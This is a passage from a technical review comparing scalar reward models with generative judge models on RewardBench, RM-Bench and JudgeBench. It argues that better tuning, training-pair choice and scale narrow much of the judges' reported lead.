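Tuning the scalar models better would probably close the gap with the judges in some of these studies. None of the teams describes a search for the scalar model's best settings as thorough as the work on its judge. Lee and colleagues report one learning rate for the scalar model and one for the judge.

NVIDIA tuned its scalar models more carefully, and its results suggest roughly how much tuning can add. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares several versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. With the regular version, the model scored 91.5 on RewardBench. It scored 93.7 when it started from a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings and each pair's loss was scaled by how strongly the annotators preferred one answer. This 2.2-point gain is nearly as large as J1's average lead of 2.6 and larger than DeepSeek-GRM's, but well short of the 7.9-point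 RewardBench lead in *Think-RM*.

The choice of training pairs matters more than the choice of loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same scalar model on nine combinations of HelpSteer3's parts, and its RM-Bench score ranged from 73.5 with only code pairs to 82.4 with only multilingual pairs. Their best judge beat their best scalar model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench, compared with 4.2 and 6.2 when both trained on all the pairs. Choosing the best models by benchmark score inflates the results for both kinds, but the scalar model had more candidates to choose from. A judge may still be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which pairs are best, since its RM-Bench scores varied by only 2.5 points across four sets of pairs.

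Two teams trained scalar models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which allows another comparison. The scalar model in *Think-RM* scored 65.7 on RM-Bench. Whitehouse and colleagues trained theirs on J1's synthetic pairs, and it scored 74.0, above the 71.2 of the winning judge in *Think-RM*, although the J1 paper may have averaged the sections differently. A scalar model trained on better pairs can therefore match a judge that beat another scalar model.

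The judge's lead in mathematics is the hardest to explain by tuning. NVIDIA's best scalar score on that section was 84.5, 6.7 points below the judge's lowest. A scalar model can get past this limit with 26 million pairs, as Skywork's V2-Llama-8B did with an average of 92.8 over all of RM-Bench, but no matched study has trained a judge and a scalar model on anything close to that many.
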